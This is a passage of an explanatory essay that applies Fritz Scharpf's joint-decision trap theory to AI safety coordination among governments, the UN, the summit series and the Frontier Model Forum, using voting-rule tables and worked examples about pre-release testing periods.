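# Joint-decision traps in international and multi-company AI safety coordination

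## The bodies that coordinate AI safety and the rules by which groups decide

A joint-decision trap is an arrangement that tends to produce worse policies than it could, but that the members able to change it have no reason to change. In the 1980s, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described such traps in German federalism and the European Community. Governments and AI companies now also try to make joint decisions about the safety of the most capable AI systems, and most of what they agree on is voluntary. Whether they are in the same kind of trap depends on how these groups make decisions and what those decisions oblige anyone to do.

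### Frontier AI and why one actor's caution matters to the rest

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, meaning those that can write, program and answer questions in many fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives a more exact definition in its statement of purpose, *Our mission*. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A new model can therefore qualify even if a rival's more recent model is better. A company that builds frontier models is called a frontier developer, or lab.

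Legislators wanted something easier to measure, so they chose the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below the American ones.

One country's decision about a frontier AI model affects people in others. A company may train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access nearly everywhere, so if testers at home miss a dangerous flaw, users abroad are exposed to it too. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments wrote that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

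Competition is the other link. Suppose a lab holds back a finished model for three months to check whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Everybody benefits from the check, but only the lab loses customers to a rival that did not wait. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the think tank's summary of the scientific report of that name, describes this as a difficult trade-off between speed to market and safety. Governments face a similar trade-off when they fear that strict rules will drive investment elsewhere. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the European Union warned against a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its standards to keep up with the others, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272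 experts, thought those who govern AI were highly vulnerable to the same pressure, because competition shapes which policies they pursue at all. This is one person's judgement, but it seems plausible.

If every lab waited three months, none would lose ground to another. This is the basic case for coordinating.

### Who coordinates

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In November 2024, the institutes and equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a network; China is not a member. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations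 driven forward*. The network mainly produces non-binding advice, such as the guidance for outside evaluators in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a "forum" and lists what the members "plan" to do "as appropriate", but it sets no voting rule and imposes no duties.

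The summit series has no fixed membership. According to Alanoca and Okolo (2026) in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a different government hosts each meeting, starting with Bletchley Park in England in 2023, followed by Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva next in 2027. Participants who agree with the closing declaration sign it. Computer Weekly reported that 28 governments and the European Union signed at Bletchley. In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a text with no binding commitments, as The Brussels Times reported in *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still relies on informal governance, agendas that depend on the host, and an ad hoc secretariat.

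The United Nations' AI processes are open to all 193 member states. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the member states created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, and its two chairs write a summary of it. Neither covers military AI or can give orders to a state. The first full Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members specifically on AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Outside the UN, 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed an agreement that same month to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Xinhua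 reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The companies have the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that dates from 2023 and lives on its members' fees. Its board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The Forum identifies best practices and helps its members share safety information. The nearest thing to an obligation is the price of entry: under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it reviews the safety of its models and that a review may delay or suspend a release. But the reviews are the company's own. (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a separate standards body, according to press reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority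 for Frontier AI*.)

European Union law is the exception because it is binding. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and makes transparency and testing compulsory, while some other governments rely on voluntary promises from companies. Ministers from the 27 member states meet in the Council of the European Union, which adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament.

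### Four decision rules in a group of ten

Suppose ten governments form a group, and one proposes that labs should test every frontier model for thirty days before release. How much support the proposal needs depends on the group's decision rule.

Under **unanimity**, every member must agree, so each one holds a **veto**, the power to stop a decision alone. If nine of ten governments want the thirty-day test, the tenth can still block it.

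**Consensus** requires less than unanimity. The founding treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO) defines it, and the South Centre's *Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) gives the definition in full. A decision passes if no member present at the meeting "formally objects", so a government that thinks the thirty-day test is pointless, but not worth a quarrel, can stay silent and let the proposal pass. At the UN, consensus means adopting a text without a vote. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student conferences, warns readers not to confuse this with unanimity, since states can let a text pass and still put their reservations on record.

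One objection breaks a consensus, and organisations differ in what happens next. In the UN General Assembly, a single state can insist on a vote, but a majority can then adopt the text despite the objection. The WTO treaty also provides for a vote when consensus fails, as Steptoe points out in *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision-making*. Yet Van den Bossche, in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making*, describes proposals that one member, or a handful out of 166, blocked. So whether an objector has a veto depends on whether the other members go on to vote, not on whether the treaty allows them to.

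A **simple majority** is more than half, so six of the ten. A **qualified majority** is any threshold above half and below all, such as seven of the ten. The Council of the EU uses a qualified majority with two conditions. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. To protect small states from large ones, the rules also require at least four members to block a law, so three big countries cannot block one even if they hold more than 35% of the population. The Council passes about 80% of EU legislation this way and requires unanimity on subjects that governments consider sensitive, such as foreign policy, the long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes.

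Abstentions complicate all of this. The table shows what happens to the thirty-day test under each rule when some members neither support nor oppose it. (Under consensus nobody counts votes, so "abstain" there means keeping quiet.)

| Rule | 9 for, 1 against | 6 for, 4 abstain | 3 for, 7 abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | fails | passes | passes |
| Unanimity, where all ten must vote yes | fails | fails | fails |
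| Unanimity, where abstaining does not block | fails | passes | passes |
| Qualified majority, 7 of all 10 members | passes | fails | fails |
| Simple majority of all members | passes | passes | fails |
| Simple majority of votes cast | passes | passes | passes |

In the middle column, nobody opposes the test. It passes under consensus but fails under the qualified majority because only six members vote yes and seven yes votes are needed. Under that rule, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, an abstention in the Council counts as a vote against.

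Under the Council's unanimity rule, on the other hand, an abstention does not stop a decision; Eurofound's *Council voting procedure* traces this to Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If 14 of the 27 states vote yes and the other 13 abstain, a proposal that needs unanimity can pass, while one that needs a qualified majority falls one vote short. Unanimity is therefore easier to reach than a qualified majority when about half the states are indifferent to a proposal, but harder when a single state is determined to oppose it.

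The two simple-majority rows differ in how the majority is counted. In the Council, it is a majority of all member states, whether or not they vote, as EU Monitor notes in *Council decides by simple majority*. The WTO's fallback vote counts only the votes cast, so three governments out of ten can pass a motion if the other seven don't vote.

### Adopting a text, signing it and obeying it

All these rules determine only whether a group adopts a text, not whether a given member signs it or whether anybody has to obey it. People easily confuse the three, partly because "agreeing to" something can mean any of them in everyday speech.

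The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the AI panel and the Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025. States had nothing to sign, and the resolution put them under no legal duty, since the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations and only the Security Council can pass binding ones. Diplomats still spend hours on every word of such texts and adopt roughly 80% of them by consensus. The United Nations guide explains that when nobody can enforce a text, the best hope of getting states to carry it out is to have them all accept it, because states that lost a vote are less likely to act on it. A body that cannot bind its members therefore has a reason to seek everyone's agreement even when no rule requires it, though this means compromising on the wording.

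A government that dislikes a summit declaration cannot veto it, because the others can publish it without that government's signature. It may still have considerable influence if the host wants its signature badly enough to soften the wording, but this is bargaining power and would remain under any change in the voting rule. The governments that sign take on no legal duty.

In the EU, by contrast, a state that votes against a law and loses must still apply it, and cannot avoid it by refusing to sign. (A few states have negotiated opt-outs from whole policy areas, such as the euro.) A government that opposes a law has to block it in the Council or accept it, so the choice between unanimity and qualified majority matters much more there than in a body that issues advice. States can choose whether to join a treaty, but those that join take on duties.

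Suppose the thirty-day test in the imaginary club of ten is only a recommendation. If the tenth government objects, the club can't issue a joint document, but the other nine can still make their own labs run the test. If only the club may set such rules, the same objection blocks the test everywhere.

Apart from EU law, the bodies that coordinate AI safety have mostly produced advice, summaries and declarations. Vetoes could be the cause, if reluctant members hold out until the rest settle for whatever the least willing will accept, and nobody can change the rule that allows this. Or the members may never have given these bodies decisions worth vetoing, so a government or lab that disagrees can just stay away or ignore the result. A different voting rule might fix the first problem but would do very little about the second.

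## The joint-decision trap as Fritz Scharpf defined it

Scharpf wanted to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, disappointed almost everybody yet neither improved nor fell apart. By 1986 it had doubled from six members to twelve, but its farm policy wasted billions and a quarrel over Britain's budget payments had nearly wrecked it in 1984. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) called this "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress" (a German version appeared in 1985). He blamed the way the Community made decisions, rather than historical accident or strong personalities such as Charles de Gaulle, because he and his colleagues had already found the same pattern in West Germany, which had no equivalent of de Gaulle.

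### Germany's joint tasks

The West German federal government shared most of its powers with the Länder, the states that make up the federation. The upper house, the Bundesrat, consists of the governments of the Länder, and in practice all important federal laws needed its agreement. A constitutional reform in 1969 extended the sharing further, by having the federal government and the eleven Länder plan and pay together for university buildings, regional industrial policy and the modernisation of farming. Federal money would also go into hospitals, housing and urban transport, and the two levels would plan education jointly.

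The German federal government and the states (Länder) had good reasons to make some decisions jointly. A small state may not build a large hospital if many of the patients would come from neighboring states. The states had also been outbidding one another with subsidies to attract factories, and none of them could safely stop unless the others did too.

Hospitals soon got too much money. The joint programme repaid the full cost of investments, and health insurers already had to cover hospitals' running costs in full. Each Land had a share of the federal funds based on its population and didn't want to forfeit it, so hospital construction continued even where there were enough beds.

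Farm subsidies had the opposite problem. The money existed but went to the wrong places. The agriculture ministers' own planning group found that the subsidies favoured the big farms of the north and took little account of need. Moving money to the small hill farms of the south proved impossible because the losers would have had to agree.

Regional industrial policy had the best reputation of these policies. The members had agreed on economic criteria and used econometric analysis to choose which areas to help, mostly rural ones and those along the eastern border. In the recession after 1974, unemployment in some old industrial regions rose well above that of many subsidized areas. The members couldn't agree to move the money, so the federal government paid for extra programmes, first for regions that depended on cars, later for steel regions, the Saar and Bremen, while the old subsidies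 continued. The Länder went back to using subsidies to compete for factories, which the policy was supposed to stop.

The education plan needed the consent of nine of the eleven Land prime ministers. The first drafts were too progressive to get it, and negotiators worked on weaker and weaker versions until they gave up in 1982. Meanwhile, schools kept their existing policies.

In some of these fields the law allowed majority decisions, but the Länder avoided them. Even a Land that stood to gain from a federal proposal would not vote for it until nearly all the others agreed. The Länder wanted to stop the federal government from playing them off against one another, as it had in the 1950s under Chancellor Adenauer.

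The joint programmes also grew, from 6.8% of federal spending in 1970 to 11.2% in 1977. Scharpf attributes this growth to each level of government getting full credit with its voters while paying only part of the bill. The share then fell to 7.4% by 1983, and in 1984 the government took hospital finance out of the joint arrangements. So members could cut or even end a joint programme when enough of them had lost interest in it, but they found it much harder to redirect the money while a programme was running.

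### The Common Agricultural Policy

The Community's Common Agricultural Policy began with a bargain between France and Germany. France had productive farms and low food prices, and wanted to sell in its neighbours' markets. German farmers depended on high prices and feared French competition. Because both governments had to agree, each got what it cared about most. The market opened without limits on production, and prices stayed close to the German level. If farmers couldn't sell their produce at that price, a Community fund bought it.

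The guaranteed price was far above the world price and above the better farms' production costs, so farmers produced more than people would buy. The subsidies rose from a little over 6 billion ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) in 1976 to almost 12 billion in 1980 and 16.5 billion in 1984, when they took up 65% of the Community's spending. Consumers paid for the policy both in the shops and through their taxes. The poorest farmers, whom the policy was meant to help, gained little, because a farm that sells ten times as much grain gains about ten times as much from a high grain price.

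Germany and Britain, the large net contributors, had the strongest reasons to object. But changing the policy required every member's agreement, and some members benefited from it. A reform came only in 1984, when the money was running out and Britain's threats to leave had become hard to ignore. It set rather generous limits on milk production and cut the border payments that had favoured farmers in countries with strong currencies. Germany promptly compensated its own farmers for their losses with national subsidies, which the common policy was supposed to have replaced.

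Unanimity explains only part of this. Germany itself had asked for the high prices, for reasons that Scharpf admits had nothing to do with the voting rule. A majority might well have made the same mistake in the 1960s. The rule matters more for explaining why the policy stayed in place over the next twenty years, when its costs were plain.

### Two conditions, and what happens without agreement

Scharpf traces these failures to two conditions. The central body's decisions depend directly on the agreement of member governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly unanimous.

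Direct dependence means that member governments themselves sit in the central decision-making body, as they do in the Bundesrat and the Community's Council of Ministers. They therefore defend their own powers, budgets and administrative habits as well as their voters' interests. An American senator, by contrast, represents a state's voters but takes no orders from its governor. Scharpf thought that direct dependence tends to lead to the other condition, unanimity. A few governments that must all live under the same rules will prefer to give each of them a veto, even if majority voting would currently suit most of them, because any of them might later be in the minority.

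Scharpf argued that the economists' case for unanimity depends on the **default**, meaning what happens if the members fail to agree. He took this point from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Economists had reasonably argued that if everyone has to agree, nobody will accept a change that makes them worse off, so every decision benefits some members and harms none.

Before the imaginary club of ten governments has any rules, failure to agree means that each government does as it likes, and the economists are right. Now suppose the ten adopt the thirty-day test as a binding rule, and after five years thirty days proves far too short for the newest models. If nine governments want sixty days and one doesn't, the rule stays at thirty. Unanimity now protects a policy that most members no longer want, as long as one member prefers it to the proposed alternative.

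The trap is worse under **pre-emption**, the legal term for a field in which only the joint body may act, because a problem then stays unsolved everywhere unless members agree on a common rule. Scharpf therefore limited the term "joint-decision trap" to ongoing bodies that members can't easily leave, which excludes one-off deals.

### Bargaining and problem solving

Even under these conditions, bad policy isn't inevitable. It also depends on how the members go about reaching agreement. In **bargaining**, each member looks after its own interests and agrees only if it does at least as well as it would without a deal. In **problem solving**, the members look for the best way to reach a common goal and treat the division of costs as a separate matter. (Scharpf also describes a third style, confrontation, which mainly suits those who want nothing to change, since you can't push people around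 if you need their signature in the end.)

Suppose a reform would bring nine members a gain of 10 each and the tenth a loss of 20, for a net gain of 70. Problem solvers would adopt the reform and then address the tenth member's loss. Bargainers can also agree to it if the nine pay the tenth 3 each, or 27 in total, which leaves all ten better off by 7. Side payments of this kind have kept many joint decision-making bodies working.

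But Scharpf lists cases in which nobody can work out or afford the payment. A member may stand to lose sovereignty or autonomy, which has no price. The losses may be certain and the gains vague, so that the nine don't know what they can offer. Or the whole group may be losing, with each member so busy protecting its own share that nobody attends to the total. Bargainers will then miss achievable gains or fail to prevent avoidable losses. A member that likes the reform may also threaten a veto to get a bigger payment.

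Problem solving needs trust and some sense of a common identity or danger. Scharpf cites Peter Katzenstein's finding that small European states reach agreement more easily than large ones because they know how vulnerable they are. Economic growth also helps, since it is easier to be generous when everybody is gaining. The Community had little of either by the late 1970s, because its members had left NATO to deal with their most serious common danger, the military one, and the long boom was over.

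The German Länder, which also disagreed about goals, fell back on simple rules for dividing money. Each Land got the same amount per head or, if that wasn't possible, at least as much as before. These rules prevented quarrels, but they also meant that the money rarely went where people needed it.

Decision style is the hardest part of the theory to verify. Voting rules are written down, but researchers have to interpret whether ministers were bargaining or solving a problem, and they can easily infer the style from the outcome it is meant to explain.

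### Why the members keep their vetoes

So far, "trap" has meant that a joint body gets stuck with poor policies. Scharpf also uses the word to mean that the body cannot reform itself, and he considers this sense more important.

In the 1970s, the German federal government urgently needed the Länder to cooperate against unemployment and inflation. The Länder never flatly refused, because that might have turned their veto into a public scandal. Instead, they offered compromises on policy and asked for money and more control in return. The federal government had to accept, which solved the immediate problem but left it weaker when the next one arose. Its share of total public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. Similarly, the governments most sceptical of integration in the European Community would rather accept policies they disliked than give up their veto.

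Near the end of the article, Scharpf defines the trap more precisely. He calls the tendency towards poor policies "inherent (non-accidental)" and judges those policies against what a single government of similar size and resources could do. Yet the arrangement is a "local optimum" for all participants that might have the power to change it, meaning that any small change would leave them worse off, even if a much larger one would leave them better off. Gradual reform therefore doesn't work. The members would have to make a large change and accept losses in the meantime, unless an outside shock or a collapse in performance made their present position unbearable. Scharpf thought both unlikely but possible.

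The comparison with a single government is hard to make because nobody can observe how a unified European state would have handled farm prices. It is easier to check whether a policy has failed to meet its original aims, as the farm policy had.

In *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?* (2005), Scharpf traced a failed attempt to reform Germany's constitution. By 2003, politicians of all major parties complained that the Bundesrat's vetoes were paralysing the country, and they set up a commission of sixteen Land leaders and sixteen members of the federal parliament. Any constitutional change needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. Before the talks began, the eastern and the small western Länder got three subjects removed from the agenda: the borders of the Länder, the payments from rich to poor ones, and the right to set their own taxes.

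The commission then turned to a rule that gave the Bundesrat a veto over federal laws that told Land administrations how to proceed. The federal government could have avoided the veto on its own, simply by leaving such instructions out of its laws. But the Länder presented this change as a sacrifice and demanded, as compensation, a new veto over laws that imposed significant costs on them.

In July 2004, the constitutional court read the federal government's powers so narrowly that much existing federal law became open to challenge, which made failure to agree riskier for the federal side. By November it was offering to hand 26 powers to the Länder. Several of these were dropped in the negotiations, partly because the poorer Länder feared competition from the richer ones. The richer Länder had hoped for control of economic and social policy, but instead got powers over matters like shop opening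 hours and noise from leisure activities. They insisted on control of education, which the federal side would not give up completely, and the reform collapsed on 17 December 2004, although the negotiators had agreed on about 80% of the issues.

Scharpf points out that the refusal wasn't quite rational, since the agreed points would apparently have left everyone better off than no deal. Disappointment played a part, so joint bodies can fail for reasons other than calculated self-interest. He suggested letting individual Länder opt out of certain federal laws, so that Bavaria could gain autonomy without forcing it on Bremen.

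After the 2005 election the two largest parties governed together, and in 2006 they did pass a reform, which reduced the Bundesrat's vetoes and allowed the Länder to depart from federal law in some fields. The trap had lasted for decades, but a government with enough support in both houses could loosen it.

### The 2006 revision and the value of a single proposer

In a 2006 article, *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited*, Scharpf kept his original account but limited it to the joint-decision mode, one of three modes of European governance. In this mode, which covers most EU legislation, the European Commission (the EU's executive) has to propose a law before the Council and the European Parliament can adopt it. In the intergovernmental mode, governments negotiate with one another and each decides for itself. In the supranational mode, the European Court of Justice, the European Central Bank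 or the Commission can decide without asking the governments.

Governments have vetoes in the intergovernmental mode too, but Scharpf considers it less of a trap because negotiation there is voluntary rather than compulsory, a distinction he explains again in *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (2016). In **compulsory** negotiation, members may not act alone and can reach certain aims only through nearly universal agreement. In **voluntary** negotiation, a deal binds only those who accept it, and the rest can stay out. The Schengen Agreement, which abolished border checks between a few countries and later became part of EU law, came about this way. A government that refuses to join a voluntary agreement loses its influence over it, while a government that refuses in a compulsory system stops everyone.

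The 2006 article also deals with the sheer work of finding a text that all members can accept. Suppose there are N members and each has a separate concerns. If they negotiate with one another directly, each concern of each member has to be checked against each concern of every other member, which makes

N(N − 1)a² checks.

With ten members and three concerns each, this is 10 × 9 × 3² = 810. (The formula counts France's check against Germany and Germany's against France separately. Counting each pair once gives 405.) If a single central proposer drafts the text, it only has to check its draft against each concern once:

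N·a = 10 × 3 = 30.

The gap widens quickly as a group grows. With 27 members, the figures are 6,318 and 81. This helps explain how the Commission, which drafts EU laws, can find agreements that dozens of governments negotiating in pairs would miss. But a central proposer only saves effort and doesn't remove anyone's veto. If one member objects to every possible version of the thirty-day test, the group still can't agree, although a central proposer will find this out sooner.

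### Europe kept integrating

One objection to the theory is that the Community did not stay stuck. The Single European Act of 1986 extended qualified majority voting, and a large amount of single-market legislation followed, then later a common currency. Scharpf was too pessimistic in 1988 when he predicted, based on German experience, that relaxing the unanimity rule might make little difference in practice.

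Scharpf concedes that there is more effective European legislation than a simple count of vetoes would suggest. He explains this partly by pointing out that much of the integration came from the Court, which didn't need the governments' agreement. Its *Cassis* ruling in the late 1970s also changed what happened if governments failed to agree on common product standards. Instead of a patchwork of national rules, they now faced a court order to let in one another's goods, with uncertain consequences. Even reluctant governments came to prefer common standards that they could help to write.

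The rest of the reply concerns the content of the legislation. Governments and industries both wanted uniform rules for products, because a machine that meets one European safety standard can be sold in every member state. Rules on how goods are made don't open markets, and governments found them much harder to agree on. This difference fits the theory well, because governments have little reason to veto rules they all want.

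Still, the revised theory is harder to prove wrong than the original. If researchers can attribute every success to the Court or to interests that happened to align, and every failure to the trap, almost any record will fit the theory. Testing it requires comparing many policies made under similar rules.

The political scientist Gerda Falkner edited such a comparison, *The EU's Decision Traps* (2011), which covers nine policy areas from agriculture to foreign policy. It came out of a project at EIF, a research institute in Vienna. Leiren, who reviewed the book, groups the ways out of deadlock that its contributors found roughly as follows.

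| Exit | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision from above | The Court or the Commission acts without the governments' consent | The Commission used its powers over competition to open energy markets |
| Changed incentives | The Commission makes it costlier for governments to refuse | It pointed to pending lawsuits, or won over allies and public opinion |
| Another rule or forum | A majority vote replaces unanimity, or the issue moves to other negotiators | Technical committees settled the details of financial regulation |
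| Easier consensus | Negotiators split, dilute or blur a proposal, or exempt a member | Opt-outs and vague wording in environmental policy and in justice and home affairs |

Social policy offers several of these exits. *Social Policy* (Martinsen and Falkner, 2011) describes how the Single European Act allowed majority votes on workers' health and safety, while other social legislation still needed unanimity. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had thought the clause too technical to matter, but the other governments then used it to limit working hours, arguing that long hours harm people's health. Another exit worked less well. From 1992, European employers and trade unions could negotiate rules and have the Council turn them into law, but in almost twenty years they produced only three binding agreements across all industries, on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts.

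The chapter also describes a "court-decision trap", in which governments struggle to overturn a court ruling because they must all agree to do so. In 1998, the Court ruled in two cases, about a pair of spectacles and some dental treatment, that healthcare falls under the rules of the single market, so patients could be reimbursed for treatment abroad. No government had wanted this, but overturning the ruling would have required every member to agree to a treaty amendment, and they never did. Whether the governments were really trapped is debatable. It sounds more like neglect, since Martinsen and Falkner themselves write that the governments did not give the matter enough priority when they next negotiated a treaty.

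Leiren criticises the book for choosing mostly cases in which a breakthrough happened, and for seldom considering other explanations. The catalogue therefore proves that exits exist, but estimating how often they work would require including failed proposals too. Scharpf, who wrote a chapter for the book, concluded that his model still held with some changes. It had to treat the Court and the Commission as players with their own strategies, and it could no longer simply deduce what governments want from their economic and institutional interests.

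### Later tests

A recent challenge is to the premise that the Community ran on unanimity. Its founding treaty provided for qualified majority voting in many fields from 1966. That January, after a French boycott, the governments reached the Luxembourg Compromise, in which France insisted that when "very important interests" were at stake, talks must continue until everyone agreed. Most historians hold that this gave every state a veto over everything, and that the 1974 Paris summit changed nothing, although it renounced the practice.

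Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, tested this with archives, case studies and statistics on the Community's legislation. They agree that the Paris summit had no effect, but argue that this was because the formal voting rules had been working as written all along, so there was hardly a veto to abolish. Earlier writers had counted how rarely the Council voted, but Golub and Ovádek object that a government that knows it can be outvoted may give way before anyone calls a vote, so a majority rule can be effective even if nobody uses it.

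If they are right, Scharpf's European case is weaker than his German one. Agriculture is a particular problem for him. Golub and Ovádek cite one official's recollection that most of the Council's few majority votes were on agriculture. The farm policy may have survived partly because most governments were content with it. But the budget increases that paid for it did need unanimity, and so do changes to the treaties.

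Other researchers have added to the theory. Kudrna and Muller (2017) describe a "global exit", in which rule-making in an international body helps the EU escape its own deadlock, and use accounting standards as their example. Laffan (2021), in *Europe's Union in the 21st century*, argues that decision rules are only part of a wider "politics trap" that stems from the EU being a union of both states and peoples. This may be true, but it is much harder to test than a claim about vetoes.

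The crises after 2008 were the theory's hardest test. *The EU's problem-solving capacity and legitimacy in a crisis context* (2016) starts from the puzzle that, during the eurozone crisis, the EU passed financial reforms that had been stuck for many years. But a crisis doesn't always have this effect. *Exit from Joint-decision Problems?* (2020) contrasts the eurozone, where crisis led to more integration, with the Schengen area, where it arguably led to a partial break-up.

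Scharpf attributes the difference to who needed the agreement most. In 2010, once the governments had ruled out anyone leaving the euro, the indebted states depended on credit from the others, and Germany, as the largest creditor, could largely set the terms. In 2015, Germany was asking other members to take in refugees, and its economic strength made its appeals to solidarity less persuasive. The Council adopted quotas by qualified majority to relocate 120,000 people from Greece and Italy. The decision was binding on every member, but governments in Central and Eastern Europe rejected it as illegitimate, and a year later very few of the refugees had moved.

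## When a veto becomes a trap: default, exit and freedom to act alone

A veto does little harm if the other members can go ahead without the group, but it does a great deal if it preserves a bad rule that everyone must follow. Scharpf's conditions help distinguish these two cases. No published study seems to apply them to frontier AI, so any implications for AI are inferences that Scharpf himself did not make.

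### Five questions

Whether a group is in a joint-decision trap comes down to this:

1. Must all members, or nearly all, agree before the group can decide?
2. If they fail to agree, does an old joint rule stay in force?
3. Is leaving the group costly?
4. Does membership bar them from acting alone on the same matter?
5. Do they share an aim that they miss because each bargains for itself?

A group can be trapped without meeting all five conditions. Three are necessary: unanimity, difficulty leaving and a shared aim. Scharpf's account doesn't cover groups that lack any one of these. The group also needs at least one of the other two conditions, either of which makes failed talks harmful: an old rule stays in force, or members are barred from acting alone. As an example of the latter, Scharpf complained that giving the European Community power over pollution and consumer protection had mainly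 frustrated governments that wanted to do more at home.

The written decision rule matters as a fallback even when nobody calls a vote. Scharpf mentions firms in which managers and staff settle nearly everything by agreement, and suspects this works because the manager could still overrule everyone. He therefore expects the trap to be clearest in groups that have no majority vote, boss or dominant member to settle matters when consensus fails.

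### Groups that Scharpf leaves out

Besides one-off deals, Scharpf leaves out groups that members can leave very easily, either because membership is worth little or because they can get the same benefits elsewhere. If an AI safety institute learns nothing from its foreign partners that it couldn't read in their published papers, it isn't trapped in their network, whatever the voting rule.

Scharpf also excludes groups whose members' interests fit together so well, with so little sacrifice, that private and common interests never conflict. He writes that cliques, clubs and "business consortia" might be examples. Whether the exclusion covers an association of AI companies depends on its members' interests rather than on the label. Unlike firms that each build a different part of an aircraft, labs that sell competing models don't have interests that fit together, at least when a safety measure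 would delay a release. Scharpf also lists joint ventures and permanent networks of organisations among the places where the trap might well occur, so his remark about consortia doesn't settle whether AI companies can be in one.

The last exclusion is harder to apply. Suppliers and their customers, cartels, and unions negotiating with employers have some interests in common and others that conflict, but nobody in these relationships expects anyone to look beyond their own advantage. Scharpf says they are "where they want to be" and therefore not in a trap, even if an outsider sees gains that they are missing. He says the same of rivals who cooperate only because each can punish the other next time.

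So somebody has to judge whether the members really hold a common aim. Official declarations are poor evidence, because members can profess an aim without giving anything up for it. It is better evidence if members have ever accepted a loss for the sake of the aim without immediate compensation, which is how Scharpf describes problem solving. For example, a lab's sharing a safety finding that helps its rivals more than itself is better evidence than its signature on a joint statement.

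### An illustration with five governments

Suppose five governments, A to E, are choosing how many days outside testers should get with a new AI model before its release. A wants 10 days, B 30, C 45, D 60 and E 90. Each wants the joint rule to be as close as possible to its own number, and dislikes ten days too few as much as ten days too many. There is no rule yet, so the default is 0 days.

A government with ideal *p* will accept a proposal *x* in place of the default *d* if

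|*x* − *p*| ≤ |*d* − *p*|,

that is, if the proposal is no further from its ideal than the default is. The table shows what each would accept, first when there is no rule and then when the rule is 20 days.

| Government | Ideal | Accepts in place of no rule | Accepts in place of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| B | 30 | 0 to 60 | 20 to 40 |
| C | 45 | 0 to 90 | 20 to 70 |
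| D | 60 | 0 to 120 | 20 to 100 |
| E | 90 | 0 to 180 | 20 to 160 |

Under unanimity, the five can't agree on more than 20 days, because A's ideal is 10 days and 20 is as far from that as 0 is. This limit is the lowest common denominator, the most that the least willing member will accept. The five may also agree on less. If A makes the proposal, it will suggest 10 days, and the others will accept because they prefer 10 days to none.

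Suppose they adopt 20. The last column shows that A will now accept only 20 days or fewer, while the others will accept only 20 or more, so no change can pass. There is nothing special about 20 here. Any rule between 10 and 90 days would be just as stuck, since A would veto every increase and E every cut. (Three of the five want at least 45 days, which would matter if a majority could decide.)

Whether they are trapped depends on what the rule forbids. If 20 days is a minimum, E can still insist on 90 days for models in its own market, and B, C and D can have their 30, 45 and 60. The joint rule is weak, but it leaves them no worse off and gets A to accept ten more days than it wanted. If 20 days is the only period the rule allows, E has to admit models it would rather have tested for another 70 days. E can't change the rule or add to it, so it is trapped if it would also lose a lot by leaving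 the group.

If E could have had its 90 days at home, accepting 20 under the joint rule was a bad deal from the start. E might have signed because it believed it couldn't act alone, say because labs would stop selling there, or because the others offered it something else, such as access to their markets. Scharpf likewise argues that a government with no interest in joint decisions will stay out of a founding agreement unless the others offer it something in return. Problems arise later, when circumstances change.

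Suppose that after five years, models have become more dangerous. Even A now wants 25 days, and the other four want more than they did before. If there were still no rule, A would accept anything up to 50 days. But the old rule already gives A 20 days, only five short of its new ideal, so it will accept no more than 30. The other governments may lose up to 20 days of testing because they already have an agreement. If the old rule had an expiry date, A would again have to choose between a longer period and no rule at all. But if the talks then failed, nobody would have to test anything.

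### A race, a deadlock, a free rider and a rival

Weak international cooperation on AI has other possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

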